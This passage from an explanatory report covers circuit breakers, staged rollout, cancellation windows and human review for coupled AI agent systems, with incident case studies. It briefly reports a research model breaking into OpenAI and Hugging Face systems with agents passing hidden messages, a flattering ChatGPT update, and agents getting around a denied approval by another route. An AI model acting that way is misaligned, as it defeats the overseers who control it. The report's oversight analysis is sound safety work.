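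The share of approved claims would be a better measure. Suppose the agents normally approve 60% of claims, and a bad update raises this to 80% because they now treat some uncovered losses as covered. The breaker checks claims in batches of 50 and stops payments if the agents approve 39 or more. At the normal approval rate, this happens by chance in about 0.6% of batches. After the bad update, it happens in 71% of batches, so the breaker stops payments after about 70 claims on average. About 14 of those claims would be wrongly approved, which would cost $2,800 if the average claim is $200.

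Now suppose a storm brings in unusually many valid claims and the honest approval rate rises to 75%. The breaker would stop about 38% of batches although nothing is wrong. The insurer could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold to 41 approvals, but the breaker would then catch only 44% of batches after a bad update. A second measure, such as the share of dates that disagree with bank records, could help distinguish a storm from a bad update.

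None of these measures can detect a fault that leaves them unchanged. For example, if an update made the agents approve ten bad claims and reject ten good ones, the approval rate would stay the same.

### Someone who can stop everything

US shares trade on many exchanges, but the exchanges all follow the same halt rule. As long as the insurer controls every agent in the chain, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance, it can likewise stop intake, coverage, fraud and payment together.

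When several organisations share a platform, each can stop only its own agents, so a wider shutdown requires common rules. The open internet may have no central authority to make such rules. Even one developer's model can be hard to switch off. Stan reports, citing Bloomberg, that large models run across data centres designed to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of those data centres. This design keeps a service available during a fault, but it also makes the service harder to stop completely.

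A common rule does not guarantee coordination either. While preparing in 2019 for their first test of reopening after a full-day halt, the US exchanges discovered that they planned to open in different ways. They agreed on one procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. If exchanges with decades of experience could overlook this, companies connecting their agents for the first time should expect similar gaps.

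### A safe way to pause

When trading stops, investors still own what they owned before. Some are harmed because they cannot sell, but trading can usually wait 15 minutes. A research run can wait too. OpenAI's central system stops model output if the system itself breaks down, which delays the company's work but probably does little other harm.

The same design could be dangerous in an agent that controls a physical process. A car that stops in a fast lane, for example, may cause a collision. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The driverless car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is normally a sensible way to reach a safe state, but the car's software had misjudged the situation.

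In a hospital, an agent that renews prescriptions could leave patients without medicine if it stopped at night and nobody took over. A stop can be very expensive even when nobody is hurt, as when the British flight-planning software shut itself down in 2023.

Designers therefore have to decide what a safe pause would be for each action. The insurer's agents can stop reading invoices at any time. The payment service should finish recording any transfer it has already sent, or the insurer may pay twice. The hospital's agent might switch to a simple rule that continues existing prescriptions for one day and alerts a pharmacist. This fallback has to work without the model that caused the halt, or the same fault may affect it too.

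Restarting also requires spare capacity. If the insurer receives 25 claims an hour and can process 30, a two-hour halt leaves 50 claims waiting. Since the chain can reduce the backlog by only five claims an hour, it needs ten hours to catch up. A breaker that trips often could leave the insurer permanently behind.

### Running the same day twice

Researchers can save the starting state of a simulated market of AI agents and run the same day with and without a circuit breaker, which economists have never been able to do with a stock exchange. Language models behave somewhat randomly, so even runs of the same version would differ, but researchers can repeat each version many times and compare the averages.

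A useful experiment would have four versions: no breaker, a known threshold, a secret threshold, and separate breakers for each part of the market. Researchers would plant the same faults in each, such as a bad model update or a false price, and include busy days with no fault. They would measure the largest loss, the recovery time and the amount of legitimate work the breaker delayed. To detect a magnet effect, they would compare the agents' behaviour near the threshold with their behaviour at the same point in the version without a breaker. The agents would first need several days of experience with the rule, so that they could learn to expect a halt and might rush to act before it.

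If 20% of runs without a breaker ended in a collapse and a breaker halved that share, researchers would need about 200 runs with the breaker and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is feasible for a small simulated market. A positive result would apply only to the kinds of agents and faults in the simulation. Companies could check it on real, low-risk tasks by randomly assigning different breaker thresholds to comparable groups of tasks, provided the work can safely stop.

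## What staged rollout catches and what it misses

A circuit breaker can stop the insurer's payments only after a bad model update has begun to affect every claim. In a staged rollout, the insurer would first apply the update to a small share of claims, then extend it to more only if no problem appeared. The agents would be as tightly linked as before, but a fault in the update would reach most customers late or not at all.

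### How a staged rollout works

The procedure has four parts:

1. A small first group. The insurer sends a random 1% of claims through the updated agents.
2. A comparison. It compares the results with those for the other 99% of claims on the same days.
3. A rule for widening. Before the release, it decides what results would justify moving to 10% of claims, then 50%, then all of them.
4. A tested way back. It keeps the old version ready and practises returning to it.

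Comparing a group that has the update with one that doesn't helps avoid the false alarms that a storm can cause in a circuit breaker. The storm affects both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the update.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, releases its software this way. *Code Orange: Fail Small*, its December 2025 plan, describes sending a new version first to employees' traffic, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Each team has to define in advance what counts as failure and what to do about it. If a step fails, the system automatically restores the old version.

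Rolling back to the old version does not undo what the new one has already done. The insurer could restore its old agents in a minute but could not recall an instant transfer. It would be safer to hold the first group's payments until someone had looked at the results.

### How many uses a trial needs

If a fault strikes with probability p in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that strikes once in 10,000 uses, this gives:

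| Uses in the trial | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A trial without failures therefore sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. After n uses without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A system that has handled 1,000 claims without a failure could still fail on up to about three in every 1,000.

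Suppose the insurer receives 600 claims a day. A 1% release covers six a day, so it would take almost 14 years to reach 30,000. A model developer that handles ten million requests a day would reach 30,000 in about seven hours at 1%. Developers are therefore much better placed than most of their customers to find rare faults, provided the faults show up in something the developer can see.

Many faults are hard to notice. If the old agents misread 2% of dates and the new ones misread 3%, no single error proves that the update is worse. Even if the insurer sends 10% of claims to the new version and has someone check every date, it would need at least 2,000 new-version claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and collecting them would take more than a month.

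The trial also has to resemble later use. Suppose an update makes the agents read every ambiguous date in the American order, and the insurer tries it from 14 to 28 March. The date 14/03 on an invoice can only mean 14 March, since there is no fourteenth month. If customers claim within a day or two of their loss, the trial could produce no errors, and they would start in the first days of April.

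### Why interactions escape

A small release is especially poor at revealing problems between updated agents. If agents interact in random pairs and a share s of them has the update, both agents have it in only a share s² of interactions.

| Share of agents updated | Meetings with at least one updated agent | Meetings between two updated agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
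| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a 1% release, only one in 10,000 meetings between agents involves two updated ones. Suppose agents in a market have a million meetings a day, and one in 1,000 meetings between two updated agents goes wrong. Full release would cause 1,000 failures a day, but the 1% release would cause only one every ten days on average, so a week-long trial would probably miss the problem.

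Some failures disappear in a small release rather than just becoming rarer. In Xie and colleagues' formula for the spread of false claims, a claim spreads if it convinces new agents faster than others drop it. Suppose each agent has ten readers, a message has a 10% chance of convincing a reader in each round, and an agent has a 30% chance of dropping the claim. If only updated agents can be convinced, the number of agents holding the claim initially grows by a factor of 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 per round at full release. In a 10% release, each agent has about one updated reader, so the factor is 0.8 and the claim dies out. It would start to spread only when about 30% of agents had the update.

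Designers can partly get around this by updating whole groups of agents that mostly deal with one another. The insurer should switch all four agents for a given claim, rather than the intake agent in one chain and the payment agent in another. A market could update every agent in one region, but comparing the updated agents with the rest would then be less reliable, since a storm in that region would affect only the updated group.

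If two companies each update 1% of their agents in the same week, the updated agents from one company will rarely interact with those from the other during either trial. Neither company can arrange these interactions alone, because it doesn't control the other's agents, and it may not know that the other is running a trial.

### CrowdStrike: the update outside the stages

The two outages below had much simpler causes than a chance interaction between agents. In each case, the company already knew how to stage a release but did not stage one kind of change.

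CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on other companies' computers. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the company released new versions of the program to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also frequently sent out files, called Rapid Response Content, that specified which threats the program should look for, and these files did not go through the same stages.

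On 19 July 2024, one of these files made the program try to read a 21st item from a list of only 20, which crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March. The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and more than eight million devices crashed.

Releasing first to a few hundred computers would almost certainly have revealed this fault within minutes, because it did not depend on a rare event. Even if staff had needed the full 78 minutes to react, a 1% release would have crashed roughly 80,000 devices instead of eight million.

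The recovery mechanism was also weak. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could not download a correction, and someone had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July, ten days after the file's release, the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of the previous level.

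CrowdStrike improved the tool that checks these files, which had let the faulty one through. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) describes a new check for files that use more fields than the program supplies. This is engineering in the narrow sense and prevents one type of mistake. The company also added more deployment layers and acceptance checks, as CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains. The layers limit the damage from any file that crashes computers, whatever the reason.

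Only another faulty file can really test those layers. If it crashed a few machines in the first group and went no further, few people outside the company would hear of it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a lack of headlines whether the stages stopped several bad files or there were none to stop.

### Cloudflare: a gradual change with a global effect

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change that it was making gradually. The company uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor to a website is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file of traits, or features, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) gives the following sequence:

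1. Engineers began changing access permissions across a group of database machines, a few at a time.
2. On the updated machines, the query returned duplicate entries, so the file became too long.
3. Cloudflare's system sent each new file to its whole network within moments.
4. The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The longer file exceeded it, and the software crashed.

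The staged rollout limited how many database machines were updated at first, but not how many customers a bad file could reach, because any one of those machines could produce the file for every customer. Suppose engineers had updated only 1% of the machines. Each file would then have had a 1% chance of being bad, and the chance of a worldwide failure in the first hour would have been 11%.

The gradual change even made the fault harder to find. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files about three hours after the trouble began. The outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors the internet.

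Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked suspected bots turned away real people. A staged rollout monitored only for crashes would have missed this failure.

### Later outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare had another global outage on 5 December 2025, before it had changed how it released such files. To protect customers from a newly found flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare began a gradual release of a larger memory buffer. During that release, staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. They decided to switch the tool off, as Red Hot Cyber reports, and did so through a system that reaches the whole network in seconds. This second change caused failures for 28% of the applications Cloudflare serves, for about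 25 minutes.

The staged change worked as intended by revealing an incompatibility early. The outage came from the quick fix for that incompatibility, which probably looked too minor to need staging.

Two weeks later the company announced its plan to stage configuration changes as well as software. Work on that plan led to an outage on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers were automating a risky manual job, removing customers' internet addresses on request. The new program was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank in the query, so the database returned all the addresses.

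The program worked through the list gradually, which gave people time to act. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. But Cloudflare's automatic checks did not stop it, and full recovery took until late that evening because some customers had also lost their settings. Cloudflare was still building the system that would have let it return quickly to a saved state.

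The February outage is fair evidence that slow changes do less damage than instant ones, but it did not test the finished programme, which Cloudflare declared complete in May 2026. Configuration changes now mostly go out in stages with automatic rollback, and if the software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare believes the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible for a file that crashes software at once, but less certain for one that gives visitors the wrong score without causing a crash.

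### Releasing AI models in stages

OpenAI takes a new model through research, use by its own staff and public release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what happens at each stage.

Before employees can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests how it behaves on replayed records of past coding tasks. Replays let a company observe a new model without connecting it to any live systems. The insurer could do the same with last year's claims, without making any payments. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI monitors all of its output. Before releasing its most capable models to the public, it reviews the warnings from that period for changes in behaviour.

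Releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage from a fault only if the designers also limit what the model can access. A company's staff are a small group, but starting with them is not especially safe, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages, source code and parts of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. A fault at this stage could do far more harm than one in a chatbot that a thousand members of the public use for recipes.

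The number of interacting agents does not always start small, either. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, while the model was still in research. In July 2026, during a security test, a research model broke into some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be separate had left one another messages in an internal store for software components. A model that OpenAI did not plan to release thus harmed an outside company.

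Trials with real users can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it days later. A trial with a small share of users had gone well, because people tended to like the new answers. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and its other test results. A bigger trial would not have helped much, because flattery can raise the approval that such a trial measures.

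As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is one of several voluntary steps for building AI more carefully that its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too short, mainly because he wants AI development to stop.

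How well the wait tests a new model depends on what people do with the model in the meantime. Cloudflare's faulty deletion program sat in the company's code for 15 days before it ran, and the delay revealed nothing because the tests did not cover the situation in which the program would fail. If Anthropic's staff give a new model 100,000 other tasks in the two weeks and find no serious fault, the rate of visible serious faults in such tasks is probably below three in 100,000. This is weaker evidence about capabilities research, where the model may have different tools and different opportunities to go wrong. A further stage, with a few closely monitored research tasks, would test that use directly.

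### When waiting is dangerous

The main objection to staged rollout is that some changes are urgent. If a change closes a security hole, everyone outside the first group stays exposed while the company watches for problems.

AI has sharpened this conflict by finding old flaws much faster. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, reports that Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines and JPMorganChase all had outages in one week of November 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI tools were finding flaws at a "breakneck" speed, and that fear of attack forced the company to deploy fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as before. Companies that once saved such work for a weekend night were also doing it midweek, when a mistake affects more people.

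Barmann thinks hurried patches caused several of the outages, but there is little evidence for this in any single case. Nadella blamed Microsoft's outage on a hidden bug and a "perfect storm" of events. A newly installed router caused another disruption that week, a halt to US flights. It is reasonable to conclude that companies are taking more risks with their patches, but not that those risks caused every outage.

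Whether to delay a patch depends on the risk of attack in the meantime and the risk that the patch is faulty. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers with a security hole. Attackers break into 0.1% of the unpatched ones each day, and there is a 2% chance that the patch crashes every computer that receives it.

| Release | Expected crashes | Expected break-ins while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All computers at once | 200 | 0 |
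| 1% first, the rest after a day | 2 | About 10 |
| 1% first, the rest after an hour | 2 | About 0.4 |

Waiting a day is worthwhile unless a break-in costs at least 20 times as much as a crash, which it easily could if the computers hold customers' bank details. For an hour's wait, the threshold is 480 times. An hour is enough to reveal a patch that crashes computers on arrival, as CrowdStrike's file did. It would not reveal slow faults, but the company can look for those after everyone has the patch.

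These figures would change if a single attack could spread to all 10,000 computers, since even an hour might then be too long. The company would do better to loosen the coupling between its computers, so that an attacker who gets into one can't reach the others. It would then have time to test its patch in a staged rollout. Cloudflare argues that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch.

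Cloudflare's outages show the risk of exempting urgent changes from staged rollout. Cloudflare sent the bot-detection file everywhere at once because attackers change their tactics quickly, and the December change was part of an urgent security fix. Companies could instead send urgent changes through shorter stages, starting with the machines whose failure would matter least.

### Release data that would settle the question

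Post-mortems describe only the faulty changes that got through, so they cannot show how many faults staged rollout prevents. To measure that, companies would have to record every release, including those they stopped. Each record would include how fast the release went out, what share of users had it when a fault first appeared, who or what noticed the fault, and how many users the fault affected.

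The share of users who have a change when a fault first appears would be particularly informative. If most faults appear within the first 1%, staging is catching ordinary defects early. If many appear only after half the users have the change, that would suggest that interactions or heavy load are causing them, and that longer trials with the same small group would help little.

A simple comparison of staged and instant releases would be misleading, because urgent changes are more likely to skip the stages and may also be riskier. For low-risk changes, companies could instead randomize the length of the first stage and compare the damage. They could also plant harmless faults, such as a small delay or a wrong label, and see whether their monitoring stops the release.

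Researchers would have plenty of releases to study. Cloudflare counted more than 50 deployments in one week for a single system, or roughly 2,600 a year at that rate. If 1% of them contained a serious fault, there would be 26 such faults a year. Researchers would need about 96 faults to estimate, within ten percentage points, what share the stages catch. Collecting that many would take almost four years with one such system, or between four and five months with ten. The companies would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious fault, because it is hard to tell how serious a fault would have been when it reached only 1% of users.

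## Slack, delay and human review

Circuit breakers and staged rollouts give people time to deal with a fault, but an agent can act thousands of times while a person reads one invoice. People can intervene usefully only if the company keeps enough spare time and capacity for them, and if they notice errors when they look.

### How spare capacity keeps a queue short

Suppose the insurer's clerk reviews claims before payment and can handle ten an hour on average. Claims arrive at random, and some take longer than others. For one reviewer, a standard model from queueing theory gives a simple result:

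average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

The time includes both the wait and the review itself.

| Claims arriving per hour | Share of the clerk's time in use | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | None, because the queue never settles |

An increase from nine claims an hour to nine and a half doubles the average time a claim spends in review. When several claims happen to arrive close together, a clerk with few free minutes needs a long time to clear them, and another group may arrive first. Review therefore provides slack only while the clerk has spare capacity.

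With nine claims an hour, a second clerk sharing the queue would cut the average turnaround from an hour to about seven and a half minutes. Each clerk would then be idle 55% of the time. That spare time, which a manager might see as waste, lets the clerks catch up faster after a storm. If 25 claims an hour arrive for four hours, a single clerk would be 60 claims behind and need about 60 working hours to catch up at the normal arrival rate. Two clerks would be 20 behind and catch up in under two hours.

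The formula assumes that the clerk never hurries. But a clerk with a long queue can spend two minutes on each claim instead of six. The queue then shrinks and waiting times look fine, even though the clerk is barely reading the invoices.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

A queue of this kind helped block streets in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

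Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights, so the figures overstate the effect of the queue. But according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one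 that had caused the power cut.

The connection to the remote workers was fast. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of a quarter of a second or less. It also reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be plenty when requests are rare and unrelated. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour. But 829 cars could exceed that if each sent a request every five minutes. The queueing formula also depends on requests arriving independently, but in a power cut they share one cause.

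Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is consistent with this. It says the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

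Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. These changes make the cars depend less on remote workers but also remove some checks, which is reasonable if the cars' own decisions were nearly always correct. The high share of cars that drove on doesn't prove this, because a remote worker may have helped first.

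Robotaxis stopped in large numbers again on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's cars halted on roads in Wuhan, China, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope by themselves when remote assistance fails.

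On 4 July dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* attributes this to heavy traffic. Of the three stoppages, only the December one is clear evidence that reviewers were overloaded.

### Delays that need no reviewer

An approval queue holds each action until a person is free to review it, while a cancellation window holds every action for the same fixed time and then lets it go ahead unless someone objects. Any number of payments can wait in the window at once, so an insurer that uses one does not need more clerks when it has more claims.

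Suppose a bad model update causes 360 wrong payments an hour, and the insurer notices after five hours. If payments go out immediately, it loses all 1,800. If each payment waits through a four-hour window first, the insurer can cancel those from the last four hours and loses only 360. With a six-hour window, it loses none. The window doesn't help if nobody notices the fault in time, and it makes every honest customer wait. That may be acceptable for a spoiled-food claim but not for a family that needs a hotel room after a fire.

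Stock exchanges have used much shorter delays. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, a "speed bump" that gives it time to update some prices before the fastest traders can exploit old ones. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so when news makes a price out of date, the first trader to react gets the trade, even if they are only a millionth of a second ahead. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single price. Traders would then compete mainly on price instead of speed.

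Their evidence came from two investments that track the S&P 500 index, a futures contract and a fund. When the price of one moved first, fast traders could profit from the gap between them. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical gap lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, but the profit available from each gap hardly changed. Faster trading had raised the speed traders needed to capture that profit without eliminating it.

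Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later studied such races using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute in each large company's shares. They estimated that ending the races would lower the cost of trading by 17%, but did not measure the effect of an actual remedy.

The effects of speed bumps on exchanges depend on their design. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds, but exempted some orders from traders who offered to buy or sell at a stated price. These traders could withdraw an offer while an order accepting it was still delayed. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that this design helped the exempt traders but raised trading costs in the wider market. A market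 for AI agents could have the same problem if some agents paid to skip the delay.

These delays are too short for a person to read anything. They may stop agents from gaining an advantage by being slightly faster than others, but a delay for human review has to last minutes or hours. Batching can be useful at that timescale too. A clerk who sees a day's claims together may notice that thirty of them have the same odd date, a pattern that can't be seen in a single claim.

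### Approval by habit

Even with enough time, reviewers may approve whatever they are shown. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to request permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 the company changed the default for most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which a model screens the commands instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

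A better test is how often people stop dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports that testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that screens commands stopped 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue explains only part of this result. Even early in a session, people missed about five dangerous commands in six, so regular breaks would not have made them good reviewers. The result comes from a company that was replacing manual review with its own product. If the model and the person made mistakes independently, adding the person would reduce the share of dangerous commands missed from about 11% to 9.5%.

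The results are this poor partly because people often cannot tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a command that runs a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

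The problem also occurs outside coding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven. The prompts described each action in plain language and the whole session took about 11 minutes, so obscure commands and long hours can't explain the result.

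Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Almost nine in ten participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate was 32%. The participants also had no money of their own at stake.

Reviewers get less practice as agents improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. If one claim in 5,000 is wrong and the insurer's clerk reviews 80 a day, the clerk will see a wrong one about every three months.

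Maas warned that a person who oversees an AI system in name only may end up mainly taking the blame. An approval log makes it easy to blame the clerk, because it records that the clerk clicked "approve" but not that the clerk had twenty seconds and an unclear summary. Reviewers may not feel that anything is wrong. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under every arrangement, including the one that let the most overreach through.

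### Review only for actions that matter

The usual reply is to review only actions that are irreversible or involve a lot of money, and let the rest go ahead. If agents make 1,000 tool calls an hour and 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, eight an hour need review. The insurer's clerk could decide these, on average, half an hour after each request, whereas reviewing every call would take more than 100 clerks.

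Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then tires, becoming steadily less reliable. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a model sent the reviewer only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These percentages are high because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases. The simulation shows that reviewing more actions can reduce safety, but only if people tire in roughly the same way as the simulated reviewer.

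Yan's experiment, which involved real people, is less encouraging. In one version, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred ten to people, including all seven that went too far. With fewer prompts to answer, people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight, but still approved 46% of the seven overreaching actions. In another version, people set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Fewer prompts did not improve people's decisions, at least in such a short session.

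What reviewers look at may matter more than how often they are interrupted. According to Hyrax, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People evidently think about plans, though they may reject one because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from an action. For the insurer, a useful prompt might read, "This pays $4,000 to an account added yesterday. You cannot recall it."

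A company still has to decide which actions belong on the list. Yan built a program that sorts agents' tools by their consequences. In a test of rules that each banned one kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered. The insurer could sort its tools by hand because it has few of them. But if it pays by instant transfer, a rule requiring review of every irreversible action would send every claim to the clerk. A cancellation window would shorten the list by making most payments reversible for a while.

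A rule based on value would catch a single mistaken payment of $20,000 but miss 1,000 wrong payments of $200, which is what a bad model update would probably produce. The insurer should also review a random sample of small claims. If an update makes 3% of claims wrong, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong claim. But if the clerk notices only 14% of errors, about the rate in Anthropic's test, the chance of finding one falls to 34%.

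Reviewers can also be overloaded when they check only some cases. Waymo's cars requested confirmation only in certain situations, but the number of requests jumped when the traffic lights went out. A company therefore needs a safe way to pause its system when reviewers fall behind, as it does when a circuit breaker trips.

### Measuring whether a checkpoint stops errors

The approval rate does not measure whether review works. Suppose 30 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are wrong. If one clerk rejects exactly those 30 and another rejects 30 at random, the second catches about one wrong claim, but both approve 97% of claims and their approval logs look equally thorough.

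To tell the two apart, the insurer has to know the right answer for some claims. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the reviewer catches. The insurer would also need to count the honest claims the clerk rejects, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If the clerk catches 80% of planted errors in the morning and 60% in the evening, the insurer would need to plant about 80 errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

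Other signs are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often as a shift goes on, and whether they still request more information when the stakes rise. These are only warnings, since an experienced clerk may be both faster and better.

Human review also requires that the agent cannot get around a rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents by design look for another route when a user denies permission. If the clerk rejects a payment and the agent then issues the same amount as a refund, the record will show a successful review even though the money was paid. The insurer should therefore run planted claims through a test copy of the whole chain and count the money that would have left the account.

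The insurer could measure the overall benefit of the review by having the clerk check a random half of low-value claims and letting the other half skip the review. An independent audit would later look for wrong payments in both groups. If both groups lost about the same amount, the review was recording the clerk's consent but doing little to prevent losses. The insurer should repeat the comparison during a storm, or replay a past storm in the test copy, because a clerk who is reliable with five claims an hour may not be reliable with twenty.

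Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever a company measures. A clerk who learns that every planted error is a wrong date will check the dates carefully and may miss a changed bank account.

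## What loosening costs and who can require it

A company that has clerks review payments must pay the clerks, and its customers must wait for the review. Even if looser coupling keeps failures small, companies may not choose it when they bear most of the cost and others get much of the benefit.

### What the insurer gives up

In an earlier example, each fault led the insurer's agents to make 1,000 wrong payments of $200. A clerk who checked payments in batches of 100 limited the damage to one batch, saving $180,000 per fault. Suppose the clerk costs $80,000 a year and the insurer loses another $100,000 a year because slower payments drive customers away. The insurer then breaks even at one fault a year. At ten faults a year the check saves much more than it costs, but at one fault every five years the insurer would save money by removing it.

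Engineers can help estimate these figures, but the figures don't settle the decision. The customers who wait for their money may not be the people a fault would harm, and people can reasonably disagree about how much to spend on avoiding a rare disaster. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Scientists can inform the answers, but the choice is partly moral and political.

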